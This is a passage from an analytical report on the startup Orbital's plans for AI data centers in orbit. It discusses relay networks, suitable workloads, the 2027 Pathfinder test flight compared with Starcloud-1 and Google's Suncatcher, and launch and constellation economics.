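Uploading a new model is also manageable. Half a terabyte takes 40 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, or a little over an hour at one gigabit. Satellites could copy the model to each other, so Orbital would not have to send it from the ground 100,000 times. Li and colleagues report that SateLight, a system tested on a Chinese satellite, cut the time for sending software updates by 57 percent on average by transmitting only the changes, and could restore the old version if something went wrong. The saving would probably be smaller for a newly trained model, because most of its parameters may have changed.

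### Relying on a competitor's network

Orbital avoids building hundreds of ground stations, which it could not afford, by using another company's network. Starcloud would also rely on networks such as Starlink, Amazon's network and Blue Origin's TeraWave for most of its communications, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud files plans for 88,000-satellite constellation*.

Starlink is the largest of these relay networks, and its owner, SpaceX, also plans to sell computing in orbit. SpaceX could raise its prices or give its own data-center satellites priority when the network is busy. Without a relay network, Orbital's satellites would have only the backup radio, which is meant for controlling them, not serving customers.

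Amazon Leo could become an alternative. Ex Terra's *FCC Opens Third Spectrum Processing Round for Satellite Broadband Operators* reports that the FCC authorized it in February 2026 to launch another 4,504 satellites. But Amazon also rents out computing on the ground, and Orbital would need either laser terminals that work with both networks or two sets of terminals. The FCC notice does not name the networks Orbital intends to use.

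### Customers and work that can wait

Mok reports that Orbital wants to sell to "big model labs" such as OpenAI and Anthropic in two ways. It would run part of their inference in orbit under enterprise contracts, and it would sell tokens through an API, which lets customers' software send requests directly. Selling tokens from open-weight models would be the easier way to start, since no lab would have to trust a new company with its proprietary model weights. Before founding Orbital, Poon served open-weight models on an Nvidia A100 GPU that he bought and installed in a Santa Clara data center, according to TechCrunch.

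*Which Workloads Belong in Orbit?* (2026) proposes judging a workload by how well it tolerates delay and faults, how much data it moves, where that data is and how much computing it needs. Generating practice problems for training other models does well on most of these criteria. So does summarizing a large text archive overnight, although the archive is on the ground. Analysts cited by Broadband Breakfast expect orbital data centers to take on energy-heavy work that can wait, while data centers on Earth keep the real-time work.

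Work that can wait also sells for less. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced 50 percent discounts for requests that can take up to a day. Orbital would do better to compete for chatbot work as well. Amit Verma, an electrical engineer at Texas A&M University-Kingsville, told Mok that chatbots and recommendation systems could tolerate the satellites' delays but real-time stock trading could not. Robots that need a model's answer to keep their balance are also a poor fit.

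AI agents are a less clear case, because they often stop to run a program or look something up. If the tools they use are on Earth, each call adds a trip to the ground and back. At 80 milliseconds per round trip, an agent that makes 200 calls one after another would lose 16 seconds, which is noticeable in a one-minute task but minor in a half-hour one. Orbital could run the most common tools on the satellite, but a company's private code and databases would usually stay on the ground.

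### Warrants and data security

Keeping data in orbit would make it harder to steal physically but offer little legal protection. Poon told TechRadar that "every terrestrial data center can be raided with a warrant" but orbital infrastructure cannot. Nobody can walk into a satellite and remove a disk, which may appeal to a lab that worries about someone stealing its models. But Poon also notes that satellites remain under a country's jurisdiction. Orbital is an American company with an office in Los Angeles, where police could serve a warrant. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, a valid warrant can require a provider to hand over data it controls, wherever that data is stored.

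Forethought thinks AI developers could exploit uncertainty about which country's rules apply to computing in space. The same uncertainty could deter customers such as banks and hospitals, which often have to show regulators where they process personal data.

Each request would also pass through a data center on the ground and probably another company's satellites. Encryption can protect the request in transit, but the satellite's chips normally have to decrypt it to answer. Anyone who broke into Orbital's control systems might be able to read customers' data or copy a model remotely, and Orbital could not send anyone to disconnect the hardware.

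## What the 2027 test flight can and cannot show

Pathfinder, the single-GPU payload due to fly on a partner's satellite in 2027, will be Orbital's first test of parts of this design in space. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific lists the flight's aims as GPU operation, radiation tolerance, thermal performance and data downlink. Orbital does not appear to have set a public target for any of them, so it could describe almost any flight that returns data as a success.

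### Keeping one GPU running

The payload first has to survive the launch. Rojas (2026) writes in *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* that the spacecraft undergoes up to 10 times the force of gravity during launch, and individual components such as chips can undergo 50 to 100 times. Engineers can reproduce most of this on a vibration table, so a GPU that starts up in orbit mainly confirms the results of ground tests.

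Keeping the GPU running is harder. Orbital would record how many hours the GPU spends at full load, how often it restarts unexpectedly and how fast it generates tokens. A good result would be several weeks at full load, at the same speed as an identical GPU on the ground. According to DataCenterNews, the aim in April was to find out whether GPUs could operate continuously in orbit. The wording in the June list is only "GPU operation", which a five-minute run would satisfy, though this may just be a shorter way of describing the same aim.

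The test's scope depends largely on how much power the host satellite can supply. A data-center Blackwell GPU draws about a kilowatt, as much as Google's whole Suncatcher prototype can generate, and many small satellites cannot spare that much continuously. Outside a dawn-dusk orbit, the host would also need about 0.6 kilowatt-hours from its battery to keep the GPU running through 35 minutes of shadow. Orbital may have to run the GPU only for short periods or choose a smaller Blackwell product, such as the 130-watt Jetson Thor.

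One kilowatt is 1 percent of the power of a 100-kilowatt satellite, and a Jetson would use slightly more than 0.1 percent. The large satellite could run about 45 Blackwell GPUs at full power, all exchanging data at very high speed. With only one GPU, Pathfinder cannot test the switches and connectors that would let 45 GPUs work as one machine.

### Counting radiation errors

The GPU's memory reports most of its own bit flips. To find silent errors, the payload has to keep repeating calculations whose answers Orbital already knows. It also needs two radiation sensors, one inside the shielding and one outside, to measure how much radiation the shielding stops. Success would mean no permanent damage and an error rate low enough for paying customers.

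At the error rates from Google's proton-beam tests, one chip running all year would make about nine silent errors, though by chance the count could easily be anywhere from 4 to 15. A large Blackwell GPU has about six times as much memory as Google's chip, so it might also have about 20 memory errors a year that it could detect but not correct. These numbers are large enough to check whether Google's rates roughly apply to Blackwell, but too small to tell a good shield from a slightly better one.

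Crashes are too rare to measure with a single GPU. Google's results imply about one radiation-induced crash of the AI chip itself every 33 years. A test with no crashes rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about three crashes per test period. A crash-free year would therefore be compatible with up to about three crashes per GPU per year, or about 216 a year on a satellite with 72 GPUs.

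Permanent failures are a similar problem. If 9 percent of GPUs fail each year, Pathfinder's GPU has a 91 percent chance of surviving its first year. If half fail, a disastrous rate, it still has a 50 percent chance. Survival is therefore less than twice as likely at the lower rate, while failure is more than five times as likely at the higher rate. Orbital could learn more from a failure than from a success, provided the payload sent back enough data to identify the cause.

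Pathfinder is also a slow way to study accumulated damage. In a year it would receive about 150 rads behind the shielding Google assumed, far below the 2,000 rads at which memory began to show faults in Google's tests. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Greetings, Earthlings* that a particle accelerator can deliver five years' worth of radiation in 24 hours. The flight would, however, expose the complete payload, including its ordinary parts, to the real mixture of particles in orbit.

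### Cooling one kilowatt

Orbital would measure the temperatures of the chip, its memory and the radiator, along with the GPU's power and clock speed. A drop in clock speed would reveal throttling, the automatic slowdown of an overheated chip. In a successful test, the GPU would run at full power until every temperature leveled off, then continue at full power for many orbits with the chip still below the 83 to 85°C at which throttling starts.

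A short run cannot show this, because the metal around the chip soaks up the heat. One kilowatt takes 15 minutes to warm a 20-kilogram block of aluminum by 50°C:

20 kg × 900 J/kg°C × 50°C ÷ 1,000 W = 900 seconds

For those 15 minutes, the GPU might stay cool enough with no radiator at all.

Even a long run would test only a small radiator. At the heat losses Forethought calculates, one kilowatt needs 1.2 to 1.6 square meters of panel if both sides face open space, or two to three if Orbital mounts the panel flat against the host. A panel that small could be a rigid plate with heat pipes, sealed tubes that move heat without a pump. A 100-kilowatt satellite needs 115 to 158 square meters of panel, which has to unfold in orbit and probably needs fluid flowing through its joints.

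The results would be more useful for judging the short path from the chip to its coolant. Every GPU on a large satellite needs a cold plate and a good thermal connection to it, and Pathfinder could show whether Orbital's version keeps working through repeated heating and cooling in a vacuum.

### Sending answers to the ground

Orbital would test the downlink by measuring the data rate, the share of data lost and the time between sending a request and receiving the answer. The payload should at least be able to send down everything its GPU writes. A satellite can typically reach a given ground station for only five to ten minutes per orbit, which Nexithon Technologies describes as a bottleneck for computing in space.

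Even so, text is easy to send. LMSYS measured 13,386 tokens a second for one Blackwell GPU on the ground. At that rate, Pathfinder would generate about 305 megabytes of text in a 95-minute orbit. Sending it down in eight minutes would take about 5 megabits a second, which an ordinary small-satellite radio can handle. A GPU running alone would probably generate much less text.

Customers will want answers at any time of day, not just when a satellite passes over a ground station, so Orbital plans to serve them through laser relays. Pathfinder, however, will probably use the host's radio. Unless the host also has a laser terminal, the downlink test will show little about those relays.

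### What the host satellite leaves untested

The host will most likely provide the solar array, battery, steering and radio. Pathfinder therefore cannot show whether Orbital can unfold hundreds of square meters of solar array and radiator, or keep a structure 100 meters across steady enough to aim a laser.

The flight would also test the electrical system at a much lower current than a production satellite would carry. At 28 volts, a common voltage on small satellites, one kilowatt takes about 36 amperes, compared with 1,000 amperes at 100 volts on a production satellite. Orbital would need a second satellite to test laser links between its own spacecraft or the software that divides requests among them.

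The test flight cannot show whether the satellites can be mass-produced. A small team can build one payload by hand, adjusting every part and replacing anything that fails a test, but a factory producing 39 satellites a day could not work this way. The payload's cost would also be a poor guide to the cost of a mass-produced satellite, because most of it would probably be engineers' time and the launch price.

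Hosted tests are still a normal way to begin, but results can take a long time. NASA is supporting one for a power converter built by CisLunar Industries. The host spacecraft, made by Momentus, had a launch date of March 30, 2026, and testing was to start only in late 2026. Google, by contrast, received its first AI response four weeks after launch. If Pathfinder launches near the end of 2027 and waits as long as CisLunar, its first data will arrive in the summer of 2028, too late to change much on a satellite that Orbital wants to launch that year.

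### Starcloud-1

Starcloud-1 was the first satellite to carry a data-center GPU, an Nvidia H100. SatNOGS's satellite database entry, *STARCLOUD-1*, gives its launch date as November 2, 2025, and still listed it as operational in May 2026. Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU* gives its weight as 60 kilograms. Johnston says it carries five Nvidia GPUs, including the H100.

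Starcloud says on its mission page that in December the satellite ran a version of Google's Gemini and became the first spacecraft to train a language model. The model it ran was more likely Gemma, Google's smaller open-weight family, since a comment on the same page from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis mentions Gemma. The satellite trained nanoGPT, a small language model from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. These runs showed that the GPU worked, but training such a small model is little evidence of whether a satellite can train a large one.

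The satellite also avoided the cooling problem. Johnston says Starcloud submerged the motherboard, power system and GPU in a material that absorbs heat as it melts, and that the company cannot run the system continuously. A 700-watt H100 could melt about 13 kilograms of paraffin wax in an hour, more than a fifth of Starcloud-1's weight. The material must then solidify before the next long run.

Johnston reports that no fault in the H100 itself has forced a restart. This is weak evidence that the chip is unusually tough, because Google's beam test results would also predict no radiation-induced chip crashes in a few months. Johnston was more worried about the power delivery and solid-state drives.

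He also argues that bit flips hardly matter in a language model because it writes a different poem each time anyway. That is reasonable for poems, but a single wrong character can break a computer program. The model's normal variation also comes from choosing among plausible words, whereas a corrupted calculation can produce an implausible one.

Starcloud's second satellite should be a better test of cooling. Johnston describes a system of about eight kilowatts that pumps liquid past the GPUs and out to a large unfolding radiator. The company had tested the system in vacuum chambers and planned to launch the satellite in 2026. No report of a launch had turned up by early December.

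### Google's Suncatcher prototype

Google's satellite reached orbit on October 1, 2026. Google built it with the Earth-imaging company Planet and launched it on a SpaceX rocket shared with other customers (Beals, 2026, *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*).

After about three weeks of checks, Google asked the Gemma 4 model on board for a haiku about being in space. The answer came down as the satellite passed over Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). Google calls it the first AI response from a data-center-class TPU in orbit (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). That claim doesn't cover GPUs, and Starcloud's GPU had done the same kind of thing ten months earlier.

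Reports disagree about why the chips run so briefly. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026), says the satellite has only enough power to run one of its four TPUs for about 20 minutes at a time. Rojas puts the limit at 15 minutes and attributes it to heat, but was describing the plan before Google announced the first run. A Google DeepMind employee later said that the model ran on stored solar energy, which fits the power explanation better. Both limits could apply. Even if the chip ran for 20 minutes every orbit, it would run only about a fifth of the time.

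Travis Beals, who leads the project, called the flight "a very minimal test". Google wants it to last a year. The company has not yet reported how heat and radiation affect the chips. Beals says the radiators are among the heaviest parts of the satellite, even at this small scale. In 2027, Google plans to launch two more satellites with more power and a laser link between them.

### Other computers in orbit

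According to Uko (2026), in *China puts AI compute into orbit with Supercomputing-1 satellite*, China's Supercomputing-1 is meant to cut the time needed to process Earth-observation data from hours to minutes and is far from being an orbital data center. It processes images taken in orbit, so it does not test Orbital's business of answering questions sent from the ground.

Satlyt, a startup that makes software for other companies' satellites, has run Gemma on a Momentus spacecraft. The model shortened a software error report by more than 60 percent before the spacecraft sent it to Earth. Satlyt's prices start at $5,000 for one application on a compatible satellite, so a short demonstration of AI in orbit no longer requires building hardware. On October 30, the company announced a test of software that assigns tasks to four computers, one real and three simulated.

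| | Starcloud-1 | Suncatcher prototype | Pathfinder, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch** | November 2025 | October 2026 | 2027 |
| **Main chip** | One Nvidia H100 | Four Google Trillium TPUs | One Nvidia Blackwell GPU |
| **Power** | Up to 350 or 700 W for the H100, depending on the version | Up to 1 kW for the satellite | About 1 kW if it is a data-center GPU |
| **Running time** | Not continuous | One TPU for 15 to 20 minutes at a time | No figure announced |
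| **Cooling** | Material that melts | Pipes and radiators | Orbital's own design |
| **Main result so far** | Ran a Google model and trained nanoGPT | Ran Gemma 4 | None yet |

### What Pathfinder would add

Skeptics can reasonably say that Orbital plans to repeat in 2027 what Starcloud did in 2025. Another short message from a GPU in space would prove almost nothing new. If Starcloud's eight-kilowatt satellite and Google's linked pair fly first, Orbital's Pathfinder will also be well behind the best tests of cooling and communications.

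According to Payload, Orbital says the flight will test the company's own cooling and shielding. Starcloud's success cannot show that either one works. Orbital also has to learn how to prepare a payload, operate it remotely and diagnose faults.

A flight can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Starcloud had focused on heat and chip reliability, but its first satellite showed that the drives and power delivery also needed attention. Satlyt's test found that the software was logging when a delay occurred instead of how long it lasted. Orbital would rather find such a mistake while flying one GPU than a full rack.

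There is a good case for flying Pathfinder, but not for treating it as a small version of the production satellite. Its most valuable test would be a long run at full power. Neither Starcloud nor Google is publicly known to have kept a data-center chip at full load for even one complete orbit. If Orbital did so for a month with stable temperatures, that would be a new result, even with a small radiator.

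### What Orbital would need to publish

Outsiders will benefit only if Orbital releases the data. Johnston said a few things in Starcloud's radiation tests had surprised the company, but he declined to describe them because they were "core IP". Orbital has the same commercial reason to keep its findings secret, and a startup looking for investors has little incentive to publicize its failures. Google, by contrast, published doses and error counts from its beam test, which made it possible to estimate error rates for other companies' satellites.

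| Measurement | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| **Exact GPU model and its power limit** | A 130-watt Jetson and a 1,000-watt data-center GPU are very different tests |
| **Hours switched on and hours at full load** | Error counts mean little without them |
| **Longest run without a break** | Shows whether the radiator works or the metal is just storing heat |
| **Temperatures of the chip, memory and radiator** | Allow engineers to estimate how the cooling would perform at higher power |
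| **Clock speed and time spent throttling** | Reveal a GPU that stays cool only by working slowly |
| **Memory errors, both corrected and uncorrected** | Can be compared directly with beam tests |
| **Silent errors and the number of calculations checked** | Customers cannot detect these errors themselves |
| **Crashes, restarts and their causes** | Separate faults in the GPU from faults in drives, power supplies and software |
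| **Radiation dose inside and outside the shielding** | Shows what the shielding contributes |
| **Orbit, and where each error happened** | Lets others adjust the results for higher or lower satellites |
| **Data sent, data lost and response times** | Show whether the connection could support a service |

Orbital should also run an identical payload on the ground with the same software. If both made the same errors, the cause would probably be a bug rather than radiation. Raw counts would be more useful than percentages, because 99.9 percent uptime doesn't show how long the GPU ran.

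## Launch prices, competitors and the cost of the constellation

Orbital can afford to fly one GPU at today's launch prices, but nobody could afford to launch 100,000 satellites. Poon's position in the spring, according to Particle.news' *Orbital Secures a16z Backing for Space AI Datacenters*, was that data centers in space are uneconomic at launch prices of roughly $7,000 a kilogram, and that a full-scale system could follow around 2030 only if Starship, SpaceX's new giant rocket, comes into service. He told TechRadar that he expects Starship to bring the price down toward a target of $10 a kilogram.

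### Falcon 9 prices

SpaceX charges about $7,000 a kilogram for a place on a shared Falcon 9 flight, or $14 million for a two-ton satellite. Hiring the whole rocket costs about $3,400 a kilogram by the benchmark Turyshev uses, or $6.8 million for the same satellite. But to get close to that price, Orbital would need around ten satellites ready at the same time. It would still pay somewhat more than $3,400 a kilogram, because a rocket headed for a near-polar orbit gets almost no help from the Earth's rotation and so carries less.

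Falcon 9 is also too small for the full constellation. It flew 165 times in 2025, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX has stopped taking Falcon 9 bookings past 2028* (2026). At that rate, with 15 tons of Orbital's satellites on every flight, launching all 100,000 would take about 80 years.

### Starship in December 2026

Starship has a booster, called Super Heavy, and an upper stage, called Ship. Falcon 9 loses its upper stage on every flight, but SpaceX wants to reuse both parts of Starship.

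Starship reached orbit for the first time on September 28, on its 14th test flight, and released 26 Starlink V3 satellites. One engine on each stage shut down early, and *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight* (Boyle, 2026) describes the mission as shorter than planned. The next flight, on November 13, released another 26 satellites, and after about 22 and a half hours the launch tower's mechanical arms caught the returning upper stage, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). It was the first upper stage SpaceX had caught. A low-fuel alarm sent the booster into the Gulf of Mexico instead of back to the tower.

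SpaceX still has to show that it can refly Starship hardware quickly and cheaply. *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?* (Wall, 2026) notes that the company has reused a Super Heavy twice but has not demonstrated a rapid second flight with either stage. Elon Musk's target is 10,000 launches a year by 2030, more than one an hour.

SpaceX does not appear to have published a price per kilogram for satellites on Starship. Forethought estimates the cost instead, assuming that a complete rocket costs $90 million to build and that each flight costs another $5 million, falling to $2 million with practice.

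| How often each part flies | Cost per flight | Payload | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both parts once** | $95 million | 200 tons | $475 |
| **Booster 10 times, upper stage once** | $41 million | 180 tons | $228 |
| **Both 10 times** | $14 million | 150 tons | $93 |
| **Both 25 times** | $7.6 million | 150 tons | $51 |
| **Both 100 times** | $2.9 million | 150 tons | $19 |

SpaceX has flown each of its reused boosters only twice. By the same arithmetic, a launch would cost about $360 a kilogram if each booster flew twice, with a new upper stage each time, and the rocket carried 180 tons per flight. The flights so far probably carried much less.

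Poon's figure of $10 a kilogram is lower than any in the table. Forethought estimates that propellant and ground operations alone would cost about $13 a kilogram if the rocket carries 150 tons, or around $10 if it carries the 200 tons SpaceX hopes for from a later version. A price of $10 would therefore leave nothing for building the rocket or for SpaceX's profit, so it is better read as a physical limit than as a price Orbital will ever pay.

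### No new Falcon 9 bookings after 2028

SpaceX has stopped accepting new Falcon 9 bookings for flights after the end of 2028 (Dominik 2026, *A New Era for Space Launch?*). Existing bookings run into the 2030s, and the company expects the last flight early in that decade, or sooner if possible. *Starcloud raised $250mn to buy rockets it cannot yet book* (Dina 2026) oversimplifies this by stating that Falcon 9 retires in 2028.

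This should not affect Pathfinder. Orbital-1 can also fly on a Falcon 9 if Orbital books in time and the satellite is ready in 2028. Delays are common with a first spacecraft, and if the satellite slips into 2029, Orbital may have no Falcon 9 to put it on.

Starship may not be a ready substitute. It can currently release only wide, flat satellites like Starlink's, and Dominik says it is unclear when SpaceX will offer a version for other cargo, or what it will look like. Poon has described his satellites as fridge-sized. Orbital could still choose a flatter shape, like Muon Space's Condor-Ultra, which packs flat and is sized to fill Starship's payload bay (Aviation Week's *Muon Space Plans ‘Starship-Class’ Orbital Data Center* (2026)).

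Other rockets could carry a first satellite or two. Europe's Ariane 6 has been winning orders, and the Italian launch company Avio reports many inquiries from customers that SpaceX turned away. In the United States, booster problems have grounded Vulcan for much of the time since its first flight, and Blue Origin's large New Glenn rocket is out of service during repairs to its launch pad. None of these rockets reuses its upper stage, so none is likely to come close to $250 a kilogram.

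### What free sunlight saves

Suppose that one of Orbital's satellites replaces 100 kilowatts of electricity on the ground for seven years, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour:

100 kW × 8,760 hours × 7 years × $0.08 ≈ $490,000

The electricity savings come to about $245 per kilogram for a two-ton satellite. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, launching it would cost $500,000, so the savings would nearly cover the launch and leave nothing for the satellite itself. At today's price for a shared launch, they would cover 3.5 percent of the launch cost.

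Poon's figures imply larger savings. He told TechRadar that data centers pay 6 to 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and that a 40 percent overhead for cooling, which "every facility carries", raises the effective cost to between 8.5 and 14 cents. At 14 cents, the break-even launch price rises to about $430 a kilogram. But Forethought finds that Google and Meta use only 7 to 10 percent of their electricity for cooling, so the 40 percent figure is too high for the companies Orbital would have to beat.

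Other adjustments lower the break-even price. Orbital would pay for the launch at the start and collect the savings over seven years. If its investors want a 10 percent annual return, the savings are worth about $340,000 on launch day, which lowers the break-even price to $170 a kilogram. The satellite may also weigh more than two tons. Turyshev's figures imply 3.4 to 5.9 tons, which would lower the break-even price to between $83 and $144 a kilogram, even before accounting for the investors' return.

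Poon's long-term goal is to produce power in orbit for less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, including the cost of the array and its launch. A 100-kilowatt array that runs for seven years would have to cost less than about $61,000 in total. Even if it weighed only 610 kilograms and launch cost $10 a kilogram, that would leave 55 cents per watt to build it. Silicon cells alone cost 20 to 50 cents per watt, and the array also needs a frame, hinges, wiring and motors. Forethought expects power to cost 2.5 to 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour with launch at $50 a kilogram, which would still be very cheap.

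### What one satellite costs

The GPUs cost much more than the electricity they use. Nvidia does not publish a price for its racks, but Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion per gigawatt works out to $2.56 million for 100 kilowatts of computing hardware, about five times the electricity savings. (If only 79 to 86 kilowatts reach the chips, Orbital would need slightly less hardware.)

The next generation may cost considerably more. According to Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026), Nvidia's guidance points toward $100 per watt for large new installations, or $10 million per 100 kilowatts, apparently including the rest of the data center. Futurum Group thinks this favors orbit, because launch becomes a smaller share of the total cost. But the savings from free electricity also become a smaller share, and an operator loses more when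 a chip fails where nobody can replace it.

Orbital also has to pay for the rest of the satellite. Forrester's *SpaceX’s Million‑Satellite Ambition* uses the cost of Starlink satellites to estimate that the hardware for a million data-center satellites would cost $250 billion to $1 trillion, or $250,000 to $1 million each. The estimate presumably leaves out a full rack of GPUs. It also reflects SpaceX's mass production, so Orbital's first satellites will cost far more.

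With those figures and launch at $250 a kilogram, one mass-produced satellite would cost roughly $3.3 million to $4.1 million. Orbital's $5 million would pay for one, but nobody offers that launch price yet, and the factory has not yet begun mass production.

Orbital-1 will be much more expensive. If it reaches 250 kilowatts and weighs 4 to 6 tons, the launch alone would cost $28 million to $42 million at the shared price. Orbital might get a discount for such a heavy payload, but it also has to pay Reflex and its own engineers to develop the satellite.

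### What the constellation costs

The table shows the same figures multiplied by the two constellation sizes that press reports and Orbital have given. The assumed payload is 100 tons per Starship flight, less than Forethought's 150, to allow for the near-polar orbit and the awkward shape of the cargo.

| | 10,000 satellites | 100,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| **Total weight** | 20,000 tons | 200,000 tons |
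| **Starship launches** | 200 | 2,000 |
| **Launch at $7,000 per kg** | $140 billion | $1.4 trillion |
| **Launch at $250 per kg** | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| **Computers** | $26 billion | $256 billion |
| **Rest of the satellites** | $2.5 billion to $10 billion | $25 billion to $100 billion |
| **Total with launch at $250 per kg** | $33 billion to $41 billion | $331 billion to $406 billion |
| **Satellites to replace each year** | 1,430 | 14,300 |
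| **Total divided by Orbital's $5 million** | 6,600 to 8,100 | 66,000 to 81,000 |

The total for 100,000 satellites is not unreasonable for ten gigawatts of AI computing. By Forethought's figures, the same capacity on the ground would cost $376 billion over five years, including electricity. But Orbital has only $5 million, so it will have to raise the money in stages, using each group of satellites to persuade investors to pay for the next.

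Orbital would also have to keep spending to replace old satellites. If each satellite lasted seven years, the company would have to replace 14,300 a year, at a cost of about $47 billion to $58 billion. If each lasted five years, the lower end of Poon's range, it would have to replace 20,000 a year.

Replacing 14,300 satellites a year would take 286 Starship launches, at 50 satellites per launch. Forethought reports that the Federal Aviation Administration currently allows 145 Starship launches a year across SpaceX's launch sites. If Orbital could use all of them, it could keep about 51,000 satellites in orbit, roughly half the number it has applied for. The government may well raise the limit, since recent executive orders direct agencies to speed up launch approvals. If SpaceX reached Musk's target of 10,000 launches a year, Orbital would need about 3 percent of them.

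The number of launches could also be much larger. The two orbital Starship flights each carried 26 satellites, and at that rate 100,000 satellites would take about 3,850 flights. With Turyshev's weights, the constellation would need 3,400 to 5,900 flights carrying 100 tons each.

### Forethought's cost model

Forethought compares six ways of running one gigawatt of computing for five years. All six use the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware, so they differ only in their other costs. For data centers on the ground, Forethought spreads the cost of buildings, cooling and power equipment over 20 years. For those in orbit, it writes off the whole satellite after five years, the life of a Starlink satellite, and adds 38 percent to the launch and non-chip hardware to make up for chips that fail.

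| Scenario | Five-year cost | Cost without the computers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ground, connected to the grid** | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| **Ground, off-grid with solar and batteries** | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| **Ground, off-grid with solar and gas** | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| **Orbit, launch at $250 per kg** | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| **Orbit, launch at $100 per kg** | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
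| **Orbit, launch at $50 per kg** | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Forethought's widely applicable launch price threshold of about $250 a kilogram compares only the cost of power. At that price, a Starlink-type solar array in orbit supplies constant power as cheaply as an off-grid solar installation on the ground, which needs batteries or backup generators for the night. A complete data center in orbit would still cost 28 percent more than one on the grid, and becomes competitive only at around $100 a kilogram.

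The threshold is almost the same as the $245 break-even price for Orbital's satellite, but the two are calculated differently. The $245 figure comes from dividing the savings on ordinary grid electricity by the weight of the whole satellite. Forethought considers only the power supply and compares it with a source on the ground that costs more than grid electricity.

The comparison is careful, but it favors orbit in a few ways. The cheaper launch scenarios also assume lighter hardware. At $100 a kilogram, the equipment weighs 17 percent less than its equivalent on the ground, and at $50 it weighs 54 percent less. With heavier satellites, $100 might not be low enough. Forethought also treats running costs in orbit as close to zero, whereas Orbital would have to pay another company to carry its data. The launch figures are SpaceX's estimated costs, not its prices. If SpaceX charged customers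 twice its own cost, Starship's cost would have to fall to $50 a kilogram before Orbital could buy launches at $100.

Forethought expects launch prices to reach the $100 level within three to five years if Starship's development stays on track, and does not expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. In its slow scenario, frequent reuse starts only in mid-2030, and 18 Starships then make about 1,095 flights during 2031. Those flights would carry about four gigawatts across all companies, less than half of Orbital's planned constellation. The fast scenario has more than 10,000 launches in 2028 and up to 100 gigawatts in orbit by the end of 2030. Starship began deploying Starlink V3 satellites in 2026, which was the fast scenario's first step, but the next step requires rapid reuse in 2027. A reader replying to Forethought on the Effective Altruism Forum objects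 that the fast scenario leaves little room for anything to go wrong. That seems right, given that Starship has made only 15 test flights in three and a half years.

### Why the estimates disagree

Turyshev is more pessimistic. He starts from what a data center on the ground spends on its infrastructure, $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, and asks how much a satellite could cost for the same money. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt:

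$10,000 ÷ 40 kg = $250 per kilogram

$40,000 ÷ 40 kg = $1,000 per kilogram

This allowance is higher than Forethought's $100, but it has to cover building the satellite as well as launching it. Communications, operations and failed chips are additional costs. The price of a dedicated Falcon 9 is 3.4 to 13.5 times the whole allowance.

Starcloud is more optimistic. In an interview in isstracker.pl's *Starclouds path to 88,000 computing satellites*, the company predicts that its costs will be lower than those of all the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies, once launching on Starship costs less than about $500 a kilogram. It expects computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground within five years, even if ground costs do not rise. Forethought examined Starcloud's published cost estimates and found them too optimistic, though it acknowledges that the company may have engineering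 ideas it has not shared.

Much of the gap comes from weight. Orbital's two-ton satellite weighs 20 kilograms per kilowatt, half of Turyshev's figure. That would double his allowance to between $500 and $2,000 a kilogram. Building the satellite at Forrester's Starlink-type prices would use up $125 to $500 of that. If the ground alternative costs $10,000 per kilowatt, Orbital could afford to pay between nothing and $375 a kilogram for launch. If the alternative costs $40,000, it could afford at least $1,500. That is less than half of today's dedicated Falcon 9 price but well above what Starship might cost.

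Whether orbit is cheaper depends heavily on what the customer would build otherwise. Futurum Group expects orbit to match the cost of off-grid sites first, while data centers with a good grid connection stay cheaper for most work. It puts the current cost of everything except the computers at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, and attributes most of the difference to launch. Bain & Company's *Orbital data centers beyond the grid* suggests that orbital data centers could begin to scale in the early 2030s. Poon hopes to have a full system around 2030, which is at the early end of these forecasts, and he has less money than anyone else in the field.

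### Paying extra for speed

Space Daily reports waits of 5 to 15 years for power in parts of Britain and North America, and a company facing such a wait might pay more for computing in orbit. Forethought thinks space could soon be the fastest place to build, whether or not it is the cheapest, because a satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies once and can then launch repeatedly. Futurum Group estimates that orbit makes economic sense for about $1 trillion of the $3 trillion that companies will spend on AI computing by 2030, including projects waiting for grid connections and governments that want their own computing but lack the electricity.

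If launch cost $250 a kilogram, Forethought estimates that 100 kilowatts of computing would cost $4.82 million over five years in orbit, compared with $3.76 million on the grid. An AI company with more demand than it can serve might be willing to pay that modest premium of about $1 million to start three years earlier.

At today's prices, a shared Falcon 9 launch and the computers would cost $16.6 million, excluding the satellite itself. That is more than four times the five-year cost on the grid. At the dedicated Falcon 9 price, the total would still be about two and a half times the grid cost.

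Customers in a hurry can also build off-grid on the ground, which carries no premium in Forethought's solar and gas scenario. Musk's AI company xAI opened its Memphis data center in 122 days, with its own gas generation. The reader who replied to Forethought adds that many parts of the world have fewer objectors, or officials who care more about the investment. Paying extra for orbit makes sense only while launches are cheap, turbines are scarce and satellites are available, and Orbital will have at most one full satellite in 2028.

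### SpaceX as supplier and rival

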